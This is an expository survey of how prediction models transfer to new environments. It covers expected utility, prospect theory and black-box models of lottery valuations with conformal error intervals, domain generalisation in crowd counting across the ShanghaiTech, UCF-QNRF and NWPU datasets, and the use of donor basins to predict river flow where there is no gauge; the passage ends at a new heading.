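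Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, gathered such answers from 14 papers in experimental economics. Twelve papers supplied one subject pool each, one supplied two, and a study of risk preferences around the world supplied 30, one per country. Each of the 44 pools counts as an environment. The pools contain between 72 and 8,906 answers, averaging about 2,750, and differ in both the questions and the participants. An Israeli pool was asked about a single lottery, while a British pool was asked about 66. Some experiments included losses, and others offered only gains. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) revised the paper under the same title and added one important new test.

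The error measure is the RMSE, in dollars at purchasing-power exchange rates. It cannot reach zero, because people give different answers about the same lottery and the models' inputs include nothing about the individual.

### Two economic models and two black boxes

In expected utility theory, people value a lottery by the average utility of its prizes. The version tested here has a single parameter, $\eta\ge 0$, which measures aversion to risk. The utility of a gain $z$ is

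$$u(z)=\frac{z^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

with a logarithm at $\eta=1$ and a mirror image for losses. The predicted certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's average utility. With $\eta=0$, the 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars is worth 5 dollars, and with $\eta=0.42$ it is worth about 3.

Cumulative prospect theory allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. It values a lottery at $w(p)\,v(z_1)+(1-w(p))\,v(z_2)$, where $v(z)$ is $z^\alpha$ for gains and $-(-z)^\beta$ for losses, and

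$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=1$, for example, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 9 per cent. Fitting the model means choosing the values of the four parameters $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$ that minimize the error on the source.

The other two methods, which Andrews and colleagues call black boxes, are general-purpose algorithms with no economics in them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether $z_1$ exceeds 15 dollars, and predicts the average answer in the new lottery's group. The forest's predictions therefore can't fall outside the range of the training answers. Kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of similarities between the new lottery and each training lottery. If the new lottery is far from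 all the training lotteries, the similarities approach zero, and so does the prediction.

An analyst would normally tune both algorithms' settings by cross-validation within the source. Andrews and colleagues kept the default settings after finding that this tuning made transfer worse.

### Errors at home and in other pools

To measure home error, they split each pool into ten parts, fitted every method on nine, tested it on the tenth, and averaged the error over the ten choices of test part. Each black box had a lower home error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's home error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

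They then trained each method on one pool at a time and tested it on each of the other 43. This gives $44\times 43=1{,}892$ pairs of source and target, which are all the off-diagonal cells of an error matrix. Because pools differ in how predictable their answers are, two ratios accompany the raw error. Let $e(s,t)$ be a method's error in target $t$ after training on source $s$. The normalised transfer error is

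$$\frac{e(s,t)}{\text{lowest error in } t \text{ of any method fitted to } t},$$

and the transfer deterioration is

$$\frac{e(s,t)}{\text{error in } t \text{ of the same method fitted to } t}.$$

Suppose a prospect-theory model from another pool misses by 6 dollars. Refitted to the target pool, it would miss by 5, and the best of all the methods would miss by 4. The normalised error is then 6/4 = 1.5, and the deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Both are ratios, unlike the excess error defined earlier, which is a difference. Both denominators are errors on the same data used to fit the target model, which makes that model look slightly better than it is and the transferred one slightly worse. The 2025 version renames the normalised error "transfer shortfall".

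The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,892 pairs:

| Method | Average home error relative to the forest | Transfer error in dollars | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
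| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The methods have nearly the same error at the low end, since each sometimes transfers almost perfectly. They differ in the upper tail, where the forest's normalised error reaches 6.42 and prospect theory's reaches only 2.62. The forest had the lower error in about 35 per cent of pairs. It was rarely much better than prospect theory but sometimes much worse, with an error up to 32.8 times as large.

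Expected utility has the largest home error in the table and the lowest upper limit for normalised error. It also deteriorates least, but this doesn't show that it predicts well, because a model with equally large errors everywhere wouldn't deteriorate at all.

Across all pairs, the largest raw error was about $42,500 for the forest and $28,000 for prospect theory, although the 95th percentiles were $31 and $16. A few experiments evidently involved very large sums. The largest normalised errors were 33.2 for the forest and 6.0 for prospect theory.

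These percentiles pool all the cells of the matrix, so they mix differences between sources with differences between targets. Normalising removes the effect of the target's difficulty, but a normalised error of 6 could still come from a source that transfers badly to every target or from a target that no source suits. Comparing the two methods' errors, as described below, partly separates these possibilities.

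### A forecast interval for a new pool

The percentiles describe pairs of pools that the researchers already had. Andrews and colleagues show that the same percentiles also form a forecast interval for a model's error in a new pool, with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing that error.

The guarantee requires the environments to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if the pools, including the new one, are independent draws from one large population of pools. The pools may differ from one another in any way, as long as nothing known beforehand sets the new one apart. Conformal inference is a family of methods that forecast a new observation by assuming that observations are exchangeable. The approach extends it by treating whole environments as the exchangeable units.

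A model is trained on one of $n$ observed pools, chosen at random, and used in a new pool. If the new pool's answers were known, the full error matrix would have $(n+1)n$ off-diagonal cells. Under exchangeability, the model's error in the new pool is equally likely to be any of these cells. The analyst knows only $n(n-1)$ of them and sets the interval's upper limit at their $\tau$-th quantile. This is the $K$-th smallest known error, where $K$ is $\tau n(n-1)$ rounded up.

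Adding numbers to a list can lower its $K$-th smallest value but never raise it. The $K$-th smallest error in the full matrix is therefore no higher than the analyst's limit. A random cell of the full matrix has a probability of at least $K/[(n+1)n]$ of being among the $K$ smallest, so

$$P(\text{new error}\le\text{upper limit})\;\ge\;\frac{\tau\,n(n-1)}{(n+1)n}=\tau\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

For models trained on $r$ pools at once, the same count over all choices of $r$ sources and one target gives $\tau(n-r)/(n+1)$.

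The lower limit is the corresponding quantile from the other end, and the same argument applies to it. The new error can miss the interval by being too high or too low, each with a probability of at most $1-\tau(n-r)/(n+1)$. Subtracting both from 1 gives

$$P(\text{new error in the interval})\;\ge\;2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}-1.$$

With $n=44$, $r=1$ and $\tau=0.95$, the fraction is $43/45\approx 0.956$. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.908, so the error exceeds the upper limit with a probability of at most 9.2 per cent. Allowing for errors below the lower limit as well leaves $1-2\times 0.092\approx 0.816$, which Andrews and colleagues report as 81 per cent. The analyst can raise the level to 91 per cent by using the full range of known errors ($\tau=1$), but the interval for the forest's normalised error then runs from 1.01 to 33.17.

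More pools would bring the guaranteed level closer to 90 per cent, but they would not shrink the interval to a point, because transfer errors vary between pairs of pools. More answers per pool would change the errors themselves by removing sampling noise from the source models.

The 2025 version assigns the same intervals a level of 86 per cent, using the bound $(2\tau-1)(n-r)/(n+1)$. As a general result this bound is wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose each pool consists of one person's answer about the same lottery, and the model predicts the source's answer. The error from pool A to pool B then equals the error from B to A. If only these two pools are observed, the two known errors are equal and the interval is a single point. A third pool's error will almost never equal it, yet the bound at $\tau=0.95$ puts the coverage at 30 per cent or more. The proof treats the interval as fixed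 while the new error varies, but the interval also depends on which pool is missing. With 44 pools the true coverage may well be 86 per cent or higher, but the counting argument above guarantees only 81 per cent.

Even the 81 per cent applies only to a source drawn at random, not to each source separately, so it offers little assurance to an analyst who knows that the training pool is unusual. Three such pools appear below.

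### When environments are not exchangeable

Exchangeability fails if the new environment differs systematically from the observed ones, for example because of a trend over time or selective choice of experimental sites. Andrews and colleagues mention an energy-conservation programme whose trial sites had characteristics that correlated with the size of its effect.

The lottery pools have a similar problem, because 30 of the 44 come from a single study. In 870 of the 1,892 pairs, both source and target come from that study, where the lotteries are nearly identical. A pool from a new paper is not a typical draw from such a collection, so Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one environment. The black boxes again transferred worse, but with so few environments the guaranteed level is only 65 per cent.

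An analyst who knows how the targets differ from the observed pools can adjust the interval. Let $\omega(S)$ be the probability of a pool like $S$ among future targets, divided by its probability among the observed pools. The analyst gives each column of the error matrix a weight proportional to $\omega$ before taking the quantiles. For instance, if student pools are more common among future targets than among the observed pools, the errors in student pools count for more.

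Usually nobody knows $\omega$, but an analyst may be willing to assume that it lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ for some number $\Gamma\ge 1$. The interval must then extend to the most extreme limits that any such weights would produce, and its coverage is at least

$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}-1.$$

For the 44 pools, the guarantee falls from 70 per cent at $\Gamma=2$ to 54 per cent at $\Gamma=3$, even though the interval gets wider.

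The comparison between methods is more robust than the intervals. Andrews and colleagues first gave each method the weights that were worst for it. From the median upwards, prospect theory's upper limit was no higher than the forest's for any value of $\Gamma$. They then applied a stricter test, in which both methods get the same weights and prospect theory must have the lower limit for every possible choice of weights. Prospect theory passes this test at every quantile above 0.866 for normalised error, but only above 0.954 for raw error. So at the 95th percentile of raw error, some mix of targets would favour the forest.

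All these adjustments reweight targets that resemble the observed pools. They do not help with a kind of target that the original population could never have produced.

### Coverage or flexibility?

The 30 country pools can test whether overfitting is the main reason for the forest's bad cases. A flexible algorithm might learn peculiarities of one pool, such as a liking for certain digits, that are absent from the next. The country pools contain different people but nearly identical questions. People in 29 of them answered questions about the same 28 lotteries, and people in the remaining one answered questions about 24 of those. If overfitting to a pool's peculiarities were the main problem, the forest should do badly on these pools too.

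The intervals for raw transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods, and for normalised error every interval's upper end was about 1.25 or lower. When a new pool answers questions that were in the random forest's training data, the forest can predict the old pool's average answer to each question. These predictions are wrong to the extent that the two pools behave differently, but a fitted economic model's predictions are wrong for the same reason.

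The 2025 version adds a test in which each lottery, rather than each subject pool, is an environment. The test uses the 24 lotteries common to all 30 countries and pools the answers from every country. A model trains on the answers about one lottery and predicts the answers about another. The economic models transferred much better than the black boxes, and the gap was even larger than in the main analysis. The gap remained when the models trained on three or five lotteries.

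This result was almost inevitable with a single training lottery, because all the training inputs are identical and a forest can only predict a constant. The versions with three and five lotteries are fairer, though still very sparse. The country test is mostly concept shift, while the single-lottery test is covariate shift with hardly any coverage. The black boxes' disadvantage appears in the single-lottery test, which is why Andrews and colleagues attribute it mainly to coverage.

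They illustrate the difference with three imaginary pools, each containing one lottery and one answer. Expected utility and a decision tree both train on pool 1:

| Pool | Lottery | Answer | Expected utility predicts | Tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 20, otherwise 10 | 11 | 10.9 | 3 |

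Both methods fit pool 1 perfectly. In pool 2 the people behave differently, and both have a squared error of 1. In pool 3 the lottery is new. The tree has only ever seen the answer 3, so its squared error is 64. Expected utility has learned a degree of risk aversion, which it can apply to any prizes, and its squared error is about 0.02. (The paper gives $\eta\approx 0.64$ for this example, but with its utility function that value would put the first lottery at about 1.46 dollars. The value that fits is 0.42, and the conclusion is the same.)

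The theory matters a lot in pool 3. No sensible theory would predict a value of 3 dollars for a lottery whose worst prize is 10 dollars, and both economic models rule this out before they are fitted to any data. A tree has no such restriction and would have to learn it from examples.

Flexibility still matters. A forest can make such large errors on new lotteries only because so little constrains its predictions there. But Andrews and colleagues point out that prospect theory is also quite flexible, since its four parameters can approximate many patterns of answers to two-prize lotteries. Two methods can have similar freedom to fit the source data and still extrapolate to new lotteries very differently.

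The country test is also limited evidence about concept shift. The normalised errors were so low that the countries' average answers cannot have differed much compared with the disagreement among people within each country. The test shows that the methods do equally well under mild concept shift, but not how they would do between pools whose answers to the same lotteries were far apart.

If coverage is the problem, training the forest on several pools should help, because different experiments use different lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three random pools, the forest's interval for raw error became considerably narrower. The economic models still had an advantage, but it was smaller.

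### Predicting the ratio of the two errors

If coverage explains the gap between the forest and prospect theory, the lotteries alone should be enough to predict where the gap will be large. Andrews and colleagues tested this by predicting, for each of the 1,892 pairs, the forest's raw transfer error divided by prospect theory's. They described each pool by 22 features, none of which depends on what people answered. Twenty are the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of $z_1$, $z_2$, $p$, $1-p$ and the lottery's average payout. The other two are the number of answers and whether all the prizes were gains.

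The mean squared errors of these predictions, by tenfold cross-validation, were:

| Prediction method | Source features | Target features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 2.61 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 2.52 | 0.76 |

Using features of the source's lotteries alone reduces error by about 62 per cent compared with predicting a constant, while using the target's alone reduces it by almost nothing. Using both reduces it by 70 per cent. The extra gain fits the coverage explanation, because whether a source covers a target depends on the lotteries in both.

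Much of the predictable variation comes from three source pools, where every lottery had the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. A decision tree that splits only on whether $z_1$ varies in the source has a mean squared error of 1.75. It predicts a ratio of 5.47 for the 129 pairs with one of these three pools as the source and 1.43 for the other 1,763. A forest trained on fixed prizes cannot learn that larger prizes are worth more, whereas prospect theory has this built in.

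Ratios still vary a great deal within the group of 129, where the tree's mean squared error is 14.28, against 0.60 for the rest. The tree predicts a ratio of 5.47 for this group and typically misses by nearly 4, so a fixed-prize source harms prediction far more for some targets than for others. The group makes up 6.8 per cent of all pairs, so these three pools alone could account for most of the worst 5 per cent of the forest's normalised errors, though the published figures do not show whether they do.

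These results are about predicting the ratio of the two methods' errors, not the size of either error. A ratio of 5 can mean errors of 10 and 2 dollars or of 500 and 100. Dividing one error by the other also cancels much of what makes a target hard for both methods, such as high stakes or people who disagree widely. This is probably part of why the target features failed here, and they might well matter for predicting absolute errors. A low ratio also doesn't identify a good source, since both methods could transfer badly from it.

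The cross-validation may also overstate the accuracy of the predictions. Each source appears in 43 pairs. If the ten folds divide the pairs at random, as is usual, nearly every source in a test fold also appears in the training folds. The source features then partly serve to identify a pool whose other ratios are in the training folds. Holding out all 43 pairs of a source at once would measure how well the method works for a new source, which is what an analyst with a new training set would need to know.

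### Later work

*Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the paper's co-authors, includes a later version of the study. Its abstract calls the evidence that the black boxes' advantage at home does not reliably carry over "suggestive". That is fair, because the result comes from one type of prediction, two black boxes at default settings, and a collection of pools dominated by one study. Andrews and colleagues cite some support from research on conditional cash transfers, which pay families that meet certain requirements. In that research, structural economic models gave better policy recommendations for new contexts than black boxes did.

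They left open how well a mixture of the two approaches would transfer. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* develops one for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. It trains a neural network first on artificial data generated by an economic model, then on real prices. The hybrid substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained on data alone. Training on artificial data is one way to address poor coverage, because the economic model can generate examples where real ones are missing. But pricing options is a different problem from predicting what people will pay for lotteries, and the result does not show how well a hybrid would transfer between subject pools.

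Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They fitted an interpretable model of behaviour to choices from several source environments, then compared its predictions in a new environment with those of a model trained there. Across seven standard economic decision problems, the transferred models predicted substantially and systematically worse, even between problems with the same underlying structure. An interpretable model can transfer only if the behaviour it describes carries over to the new environment, and the language models' behaviour often did not.

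## Counting people in photographs

A lottery has three inputs, so an analyst can check whether one experiment's lotteries cover another's. There is no simple way to list what a collection of photographs covers, because each photograph has millions of pixels. Crowd counting, which means estimating how many people are in a picture, is a useful case because researchers have trained many methods on the same few collections and tested them on the others.

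Most methods train a neural network to predict a density map from the photograph, then sum the map's pixels to estimate the count. *Single Domain Generalization for Crowd Counting* (Peng and Chan, 2024) explains that the training data mark each head with a dot, and a program spreads each dot into a small blur whose values add up to 1. The blurs together form the density map, so its sum is the number of people. Because the network predicts each part of the map from the nearby part of the photograph, it can count a crowd larger than any in its training data, as long as each part of the crowd resembles something there. Whether the training data cover a new photograph therefore depends on how large and how tightly packed the heads are, and the total count is only a rough guide to this.

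### The datasets

ShanghaiTech is a pair of datasets. Part A contains dense crowds, with 244,167 marked heads in photographs from around the world, according to *Local Information Matters* (2025). Part B comes from street cameras in Shanghai, and its heads take up more of the picture on average. UCF-QNRF is a larger collection of varied scenes from the web, and NWPU-Crowd is larger still. The sizes and mean counts below come from *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (Chen, Xia and Wang, 2026) or are calculated from its totals. The ranges come from *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026).

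| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Mean count | Range of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 300 | 182 | 501 | 33 to 3,138 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 400 | 316 | 123 | 9 to 576 |
| UCF-QNRF | 1,201 | 334 | 815 | 49 to 12,865 |
| NWPU-Crowd | 3,109 | 1,500 | 417 | 0 to 20,033 |

NWPU-Crowd also has 500 validation images. Each dataset counts as one environment here, although all of them except B mix photographs from many places.

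### Moving between A and B

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FSCA-Net*, give a small error matrix for a single method called BL. BL adds up the predicted density around each marked head and trains the network to bring each of these sums close to 1. Its mean absolute errors, in people per photograph, are:

| Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.8 | 15.9 |
| B | 138.1 | 7.7 |
| A and B together | 65.3 | 10.9 |

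The transfer error from B to A is 8.7 times the transfer error from A to B. Nearly all of this difference arises because A is harder to count, not because B is a much worse source. Even with local training data, BL's error is 8.2 times as large on A as on B. The transferred model has about twice the error of the local one on both, with ratios of $138.1/62.8\approx 2.2$ on A and $15.9/7.7\approx 2.1$ on B.

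The normalised transfer error from the lottery study, which divides by the best local error of any method, leads to the same conclusion. *ZIP* (Ma, Sanchez and Guha, 2025) reports home errors of 47.8 on A and 5.5 on B for its best model, and dividing the transfer errors by these gives 2.9 in both directions. The directions differ when the extra error is expressed as a share of the average crowd. Moving from B to A adds 75.3 people to the error, or 15 per cent of A's mean count, while moving from A to B adds 8.2 people, or 7 per cent of B's. That difference would matter to an organiser who needs the count to within 10 per cent, but the ratio better measures how much error local training data would have avoided.

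BL's transfer errors predate the 2026 paper. Du, Deng and Shi list the same figures in *Domain-General Crowd Counting in Unseen Scenarios* (2023) and say they copied them from a 2021 paper. In another table, Chen, Yang and colleagues give BL's home error on A as 68.4, which would reduce the penalty on A to 2.0.

Training on both datasets at once gave a higher error on each dataset than training on that dataset alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in scale that are too large for one network to handle. They also tried joint training with BL and three other methods on a larger group of datasets, and the mean absolute error rose in every case but one. Adding data from elsewhere can therefore make predictions worse for someone who already has local data.

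### Does a more varied source transfer better?

A third dataset allows a comparison of two outside sources for the same target. The matrix below shows errors for DM-Count, a 2020 method that trains the network by measuring how far its predicted density would have to move to match the marked heads. The home errors come from Ma and colleagues and the transfer errors from Chen, Xia and Wang. The number in brackets is the penalty relative to the home error in the same column.

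| Source | Target A | Target B | Target QNRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.7 | 23.1 (3.1) | 134.4 (1.6) |
| B | 143.9 (2.4) | 7.4 | 203.0 (2.4) |
| QNRF | 73.4 (1.2) | 14.3 (1.9) | 85.6 |

Of the two outside training sets available for each test set, QNRF, the most varied of the three, gives the lower error on both A and B, while B, which shows only streets in one city, gives the higher error on both A and QNRF. With DM-Count, the penalty is larger when moving from A to B than from B to A. The two penalties are nearly equal in the smaller matrix partly because it uses BL.

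NWPU-Crowd fits the same pattern. Ma and colleagues trained their largest model on it and got errors of 59.4 on A and 8.6 on B, which are 1.2 and 1.6 times its errors when trained on A and B respectively. The error on A is slightly below that of DM-Count trained on A. But NWPU-Crowd has ten times as many training photographs as A, and Ma and colleagues' model still had a fifth less error on A when trained on A's 300.

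QNRF and NWPU-Crowd are larger and more varied than the ShanghaiTech datasets, so their advantage might come from size. The number of photographs cannot be the whole explanation. B has 400 training photographs and A has 300, yet all twelve methods that Chen, Xia and Wang compare have a lower error on QNRF when trained on A than when trained on B. All five methods they list for NWPU-Crowd also do better when trained on A. Adding B's photographs to A's more than doubles the training set but reduces the error on NWPU-Crowd by only 0.1 to 2.4 per cent, depending on the method. Measured by marked heads, though, A is the larger dataset, with roughly 150,000 in its training photographs to B's 49,000.

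Density could also explain A's advantage. The average photograph in A contains almost as many people as the most crowded one in B. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *L2HCount* that heads in dense crowds are small and hide one another, so a network trained on sparse crowds learns the wrong patterns. To correct this, they make artificial dense crowds by shifting a copy of a sparse photograph sideways and laying it over the original, which doubles the count and creates overlapping heads.

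The measure of error also favours dense sources. Missing half of a crowd of 10,000 in one photograph adds 15 people to the mean absolute error over QNRF's 334 test photographs. Adding B to A may well improve counts in sparse scenes, but such gains would hardly show in the average error for NWPU-Crowd.

The range of counts does not fully explain the penalties, since A's range includes nearly all of B's, yet the move from A to B has the largest penalty in the DM-Count matrix. A may have too few large heads or too few views from street cameras. QNRF's counts also cover most of B's range, but its penalty on B is much smaller, which suggests that a dataset's variety or size also matters. Training on 300 photographs from QNRF, once chosen at random and once chosen to match A's counts, would help separate these explanations. Because the comparisons here use whole datasets, they support preferring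 large, varied sources with dense crowds but do not show how much each property contributes.

### Methods that train on a single source

Since 2023, researchers have developed methods for training a crowd counter on one dataset so that it works on datasets it has not seen. Du and colleagues published the first, DGCC. It sorts the training photographs into groups with similar features and treats each group as a smaller environment. Each training step holds out a photograph from one group and favours changes to the network that reduce the error on that photograph as well as on the others.

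DGCC also uses memory banks, which are sets of vectors that the network learns during training. The network replaces its description of each part of the photograph with a weighted mix of these vectors, which limits how much incidental detail can affect the count. All the groups share one bank, and each group also has its own bank to absorb features such as its typical backgrounds. Only the shared bank contributes to the final count. Compared with the same network without these additions, DGCC reduced the error from 164.9 to 121.8 when trained on B and tested on A, and from 22.0 to 12.6 when trained on A and tested on B.

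Peng and Chan dropped the groups in their 2024 method, MPCount, because a narrow source may not contain any useful ones. Their training procedure works as follows:

1. Make a copy of each photograph with altered colours, blurring or sharpening, so that its appearance changes but the number of people does not.
2. Compute features for both versions and discard the features that differ too much between them, which removes about a tenth.
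3. Rebuild the remaining features from a single memory bank of 1,024 vectors, with a penalty if the two versions use different weights.
4. Classify each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as containing heads or not, and set the predicted density to zero where there are none.

The last step classifies whether each patch contains any head, to address a flaw in the density maps. The blur around each dot has a fixed size, so part of a large head can have a density of zero, just like the background. Patch labels are coarser but more reliable. This step contributed more than the memory bank. A plain network trained on A had an error of 21.6 on B and 200.9 on QNRF. Adding only the patch classification reduced these to 14.4 and 144.2, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 11.4 and 115.7.

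Chen, Xia and Wang published another grouping method, GBDGC, in 2026. It gathers similar photographs into many small clusters and then groups the clusters, which should make the groups less sensitive to unusual photographs. When the model was trained on A and tested on B, its error was 12.8 with photographs assigned to groups at random, 12.9 with ordinary clustering and 11.1 with GBDGC's groups. When it was trained on QNRF and tested on A, the error was 68.6 with random groups and 64.1 with GBDGC's. Better groups seem to help, but most of the method's performance does not depend on them.

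Progress between 2024 and 2026 was modest. GBDGC's error is 2 to 7 per cent below MPCount's on five of the six source and target pairs, but higher on the sixth, where models are trained on QNRF and tested on B. Some of these gaps may be noise, because when Ma and colleagues trained various models with three seeds each, the errors of those trained and tested on A had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 people, or up to about 2 per cent.

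### A better algorithm or a better source?

Someone with a poor counter can change the algorithm or the training data. The comparison by Chen, Xia and Wang includes both options for three targets:

| Target | Source | DM-Count (2020) | GBDGC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 143.9 | 97.5 |
| A | QNRF | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| B | A | 23.1 | 11.1 |
| B | QNRF | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| QNRF | B | 203.0 | 160.3 |
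| QNRF | A | 134.4 | 108.0 |

When DM-Count (2020) is trained on B and tested on A, replacing it with GBDGC (2026) reduces the error by 32 per cent, while keeping DM-Count but training it on QNRF reduces the error by 49 per cent. The better source also helps more than the better algorithm when QNRF is the target, reducing the error by 34 per cent compared with 21 per cent.

For target B, the algorithm matters more than the training source. Starting from DM-Count trained on A, switching to GBDGC reduces the error by 52 per cent, while switching the source to QNRF reduces it by 38 per cent. With GBDGC, A is the better source. Five of the seven methods from 2023 onwards in the comparison have a lower error on B when trained on A than when trained on QNRF, mostly by small margins. The three older methods with results for both sources all did far better when trained on QNRF.

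So the ranking of sources can depend on the algorithm. A plausible reason is that the newer methods deal well with differences in appearance, which may be most of what separates A from B, but cannot make up for the dense crowds that B lacks. (A later section compares the effects of algorithm and training site with an analysis of variance.)

The table probably overstates what the generalisation technique itself contributes, because DM-Count and GBDGC also use different networks. Comparing each method with its own plain network also overstates DGCC's gain when trained on B and tested on QNRF, because its plain network is weak. That network had an error of 342.6, whereas DM-Count had an error of 203.0 without any special technique.

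### Snow, fog and other narrow sources

JHU-Crowd++ is a dataset of 4,372 photographs with labels for weather and type of scene. Peng and Chan used the labels to create much narrower sources, including 201 photographs with snow and 168 with fog or haze. They trained on 80 per cent of each group and kept the rest for testing. MAN, in the table, is an ordinary counting method from 2022.

| Method | Snow to fog | Fog to snow | Stadium to street | Street to stadium |
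|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 48.1 | 343.8 | 42.1 | 262.7 |
| MAN | 38.1 | 445.0 | 45.1 | 246.1 |
| DGCC | 54.5 | 399.7 | 90.4 | 258.1 |
| MPCount | 31.3 | 216.3 | 37.4 | 218.6 |

MPCount has the lowest error of these methods in every column. DGCC does worse than BL in three of the four columns, and Peng and Chan suggest that DGCC's grouping produces no meaningful groups from such narrow sources.

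Without home errors, we cannot tell from MPCount's errors of 31.3 and 216.3 whether fog is a worse source than snow. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. Its model, also trained on fog, reduced the error on snow from 216.3 to 90.5. If both teams used the same test photographs, at least 58 per cent of MPCount's error on snow was avoidable without training on any photographs of snow. There are only about 40 test photographs, so a few large crowds could account for much of the difference.

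Liang and colleagues object to a standard domain adaptation technique, which trains a network until its features look the same in the source and the target. This can remove information useful for counting, because two datasets may differ in how crowded they are. Their method matches features only between areas of similar density, such as background with background. For the snow test, where no target photographs were available for training, they added this idea to MPCount and applied it to altered versions of the source photographs.

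### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a handful of datasets that researchers have reused for years, so the people designing a method already know the target even when the network has not been trained on it. Du and colleagues tuned their settings on the source's test set, so they did not need outcomes from the target. Peng and Chan, however, present their choice of 1,024 memory vectors as the best based on errors on B and QNRF. With 256 vectors, the error when training on A and testing on B is 15.9 instead of 11.4. A user with a truly new target could not make that comparison and might choose a worse setting.

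Small differences in image handling can also change the measured error. Farazi and colleagues tested P2PNet, a published model trained on A that locates individual heads instead of predicting a density map. Its reported error on A is 51.96, but they measured 61.26. They attribute the gap to having shrunk large photographs and rounded the image dimensions before counting. This 18 per cent increase, with the same model and test photographs, is larger than the difference between MPCount and GBDGC on any of the six pairs of datasets.

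## Predicting river flow where there is no gauge

A basin, or catchment, is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Rain and snow that fall on it reach that point hours or months later, depending on the slope, soil, rock, plants and temperature. The task is to predict each day's flow from the weather. Weather data exist almost everywhere, but a flow record requires a gauge in the river. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Funato and Sawada, 2025) reports that the world's main archive lists 10,831 gauging stations. Many had gone inactive by 2015, and most of the active ones are in North America, Europe and Australia. A model for a basin without a gauge has to be built with data from other basins.

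Each basin is an environment. Basins have maps and climate records, which collections of photographs lack, so an analyst can describe how two basins differ before anyone has measured the flow in either.

Hydrologists usually score predictions by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). With $y_t$ for the flow on day $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the prediction and $\bar y$ for the basin's mean flow over the test period,

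$$\mathrm{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

This score uses the same formula as the $R^2$ in the drug comparison, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Dividing the squared error by the variation in the basin's flow puts large rivers and small streams on one scale, but some basins are still harder to predict. If a local model would score 0.8 in a basin and a borrowed one scores 0.6, the borrowed model has twice the squared error.

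Errors during floods dominate the NSE. Suppose the flow on five days is 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. A model that predicts 1 every day is exactly right on four of them, but its NSE is $1-25/20=-0.25$.

### Borrowing from a donor basin

The older models treat a basin as a few leaking stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Their parameters include how much each store holds and how fast it drains. Hydrologists calibrate such a model by adjusting the parameters until the simulated flow matches the gauge record. Where there is no record, they can copy the parameters from a gauged "donor" basin, either the nearest one or the one with the most similar physical attributes. They can also use regression to relate the parameters to basin attributes across many gauged basins, then calculate parameters for the new basin from its attributes.

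In *Spatial proximity, physical similarity, regression and ungaged catchments* (2008), Oudin and co-authors compared these approaches using two models and daily data from 913 French catchments. Proximity worked best, followed by physical similarity. Regression did worst, hardly better than using one set of median parameters for the whole country. All three did far worse than models calibrated on the target catchment's own record. *Catchment variability and parameter estimation in multi-objective regionalisation of a rainfall-runoff model* (2010) found similarly poor results for regression in England and Wales, where the resulting parameters generally did no better than default values.

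Proximity probably works because neighbouring basins share unmeasured features, such as the rock beneath them. Regression has the further problem that the calibrated values it learns from are partly arbitrary, because quite different parameter sets can fit the same flow record about equally well.

Basins that look similar do not always behave alike. Oudin, Kay and colleagues (2010), in *Are seemingly physically similar catchments truly hydrologically similar?*, counted two basins as behaving similarly if one's parameters worked in the other. For each catchment, they compared the pool of basins that looked similar with the pool that behaved similarly. The two pools overlapped significantly for only 60 per cent of the catchments. For the other 40 per cent, the measured attributes were little help in finding a good donor, although the most similar basin could still have been one.

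Oudin and colleagues give two main reasons. Some catchments behave unusually, so good donors are scarce whatever the search method. For others, the available attributes describe conditions underground poorly, and better geological data might identify a suitable donor.

### Five source regions for the same rivers

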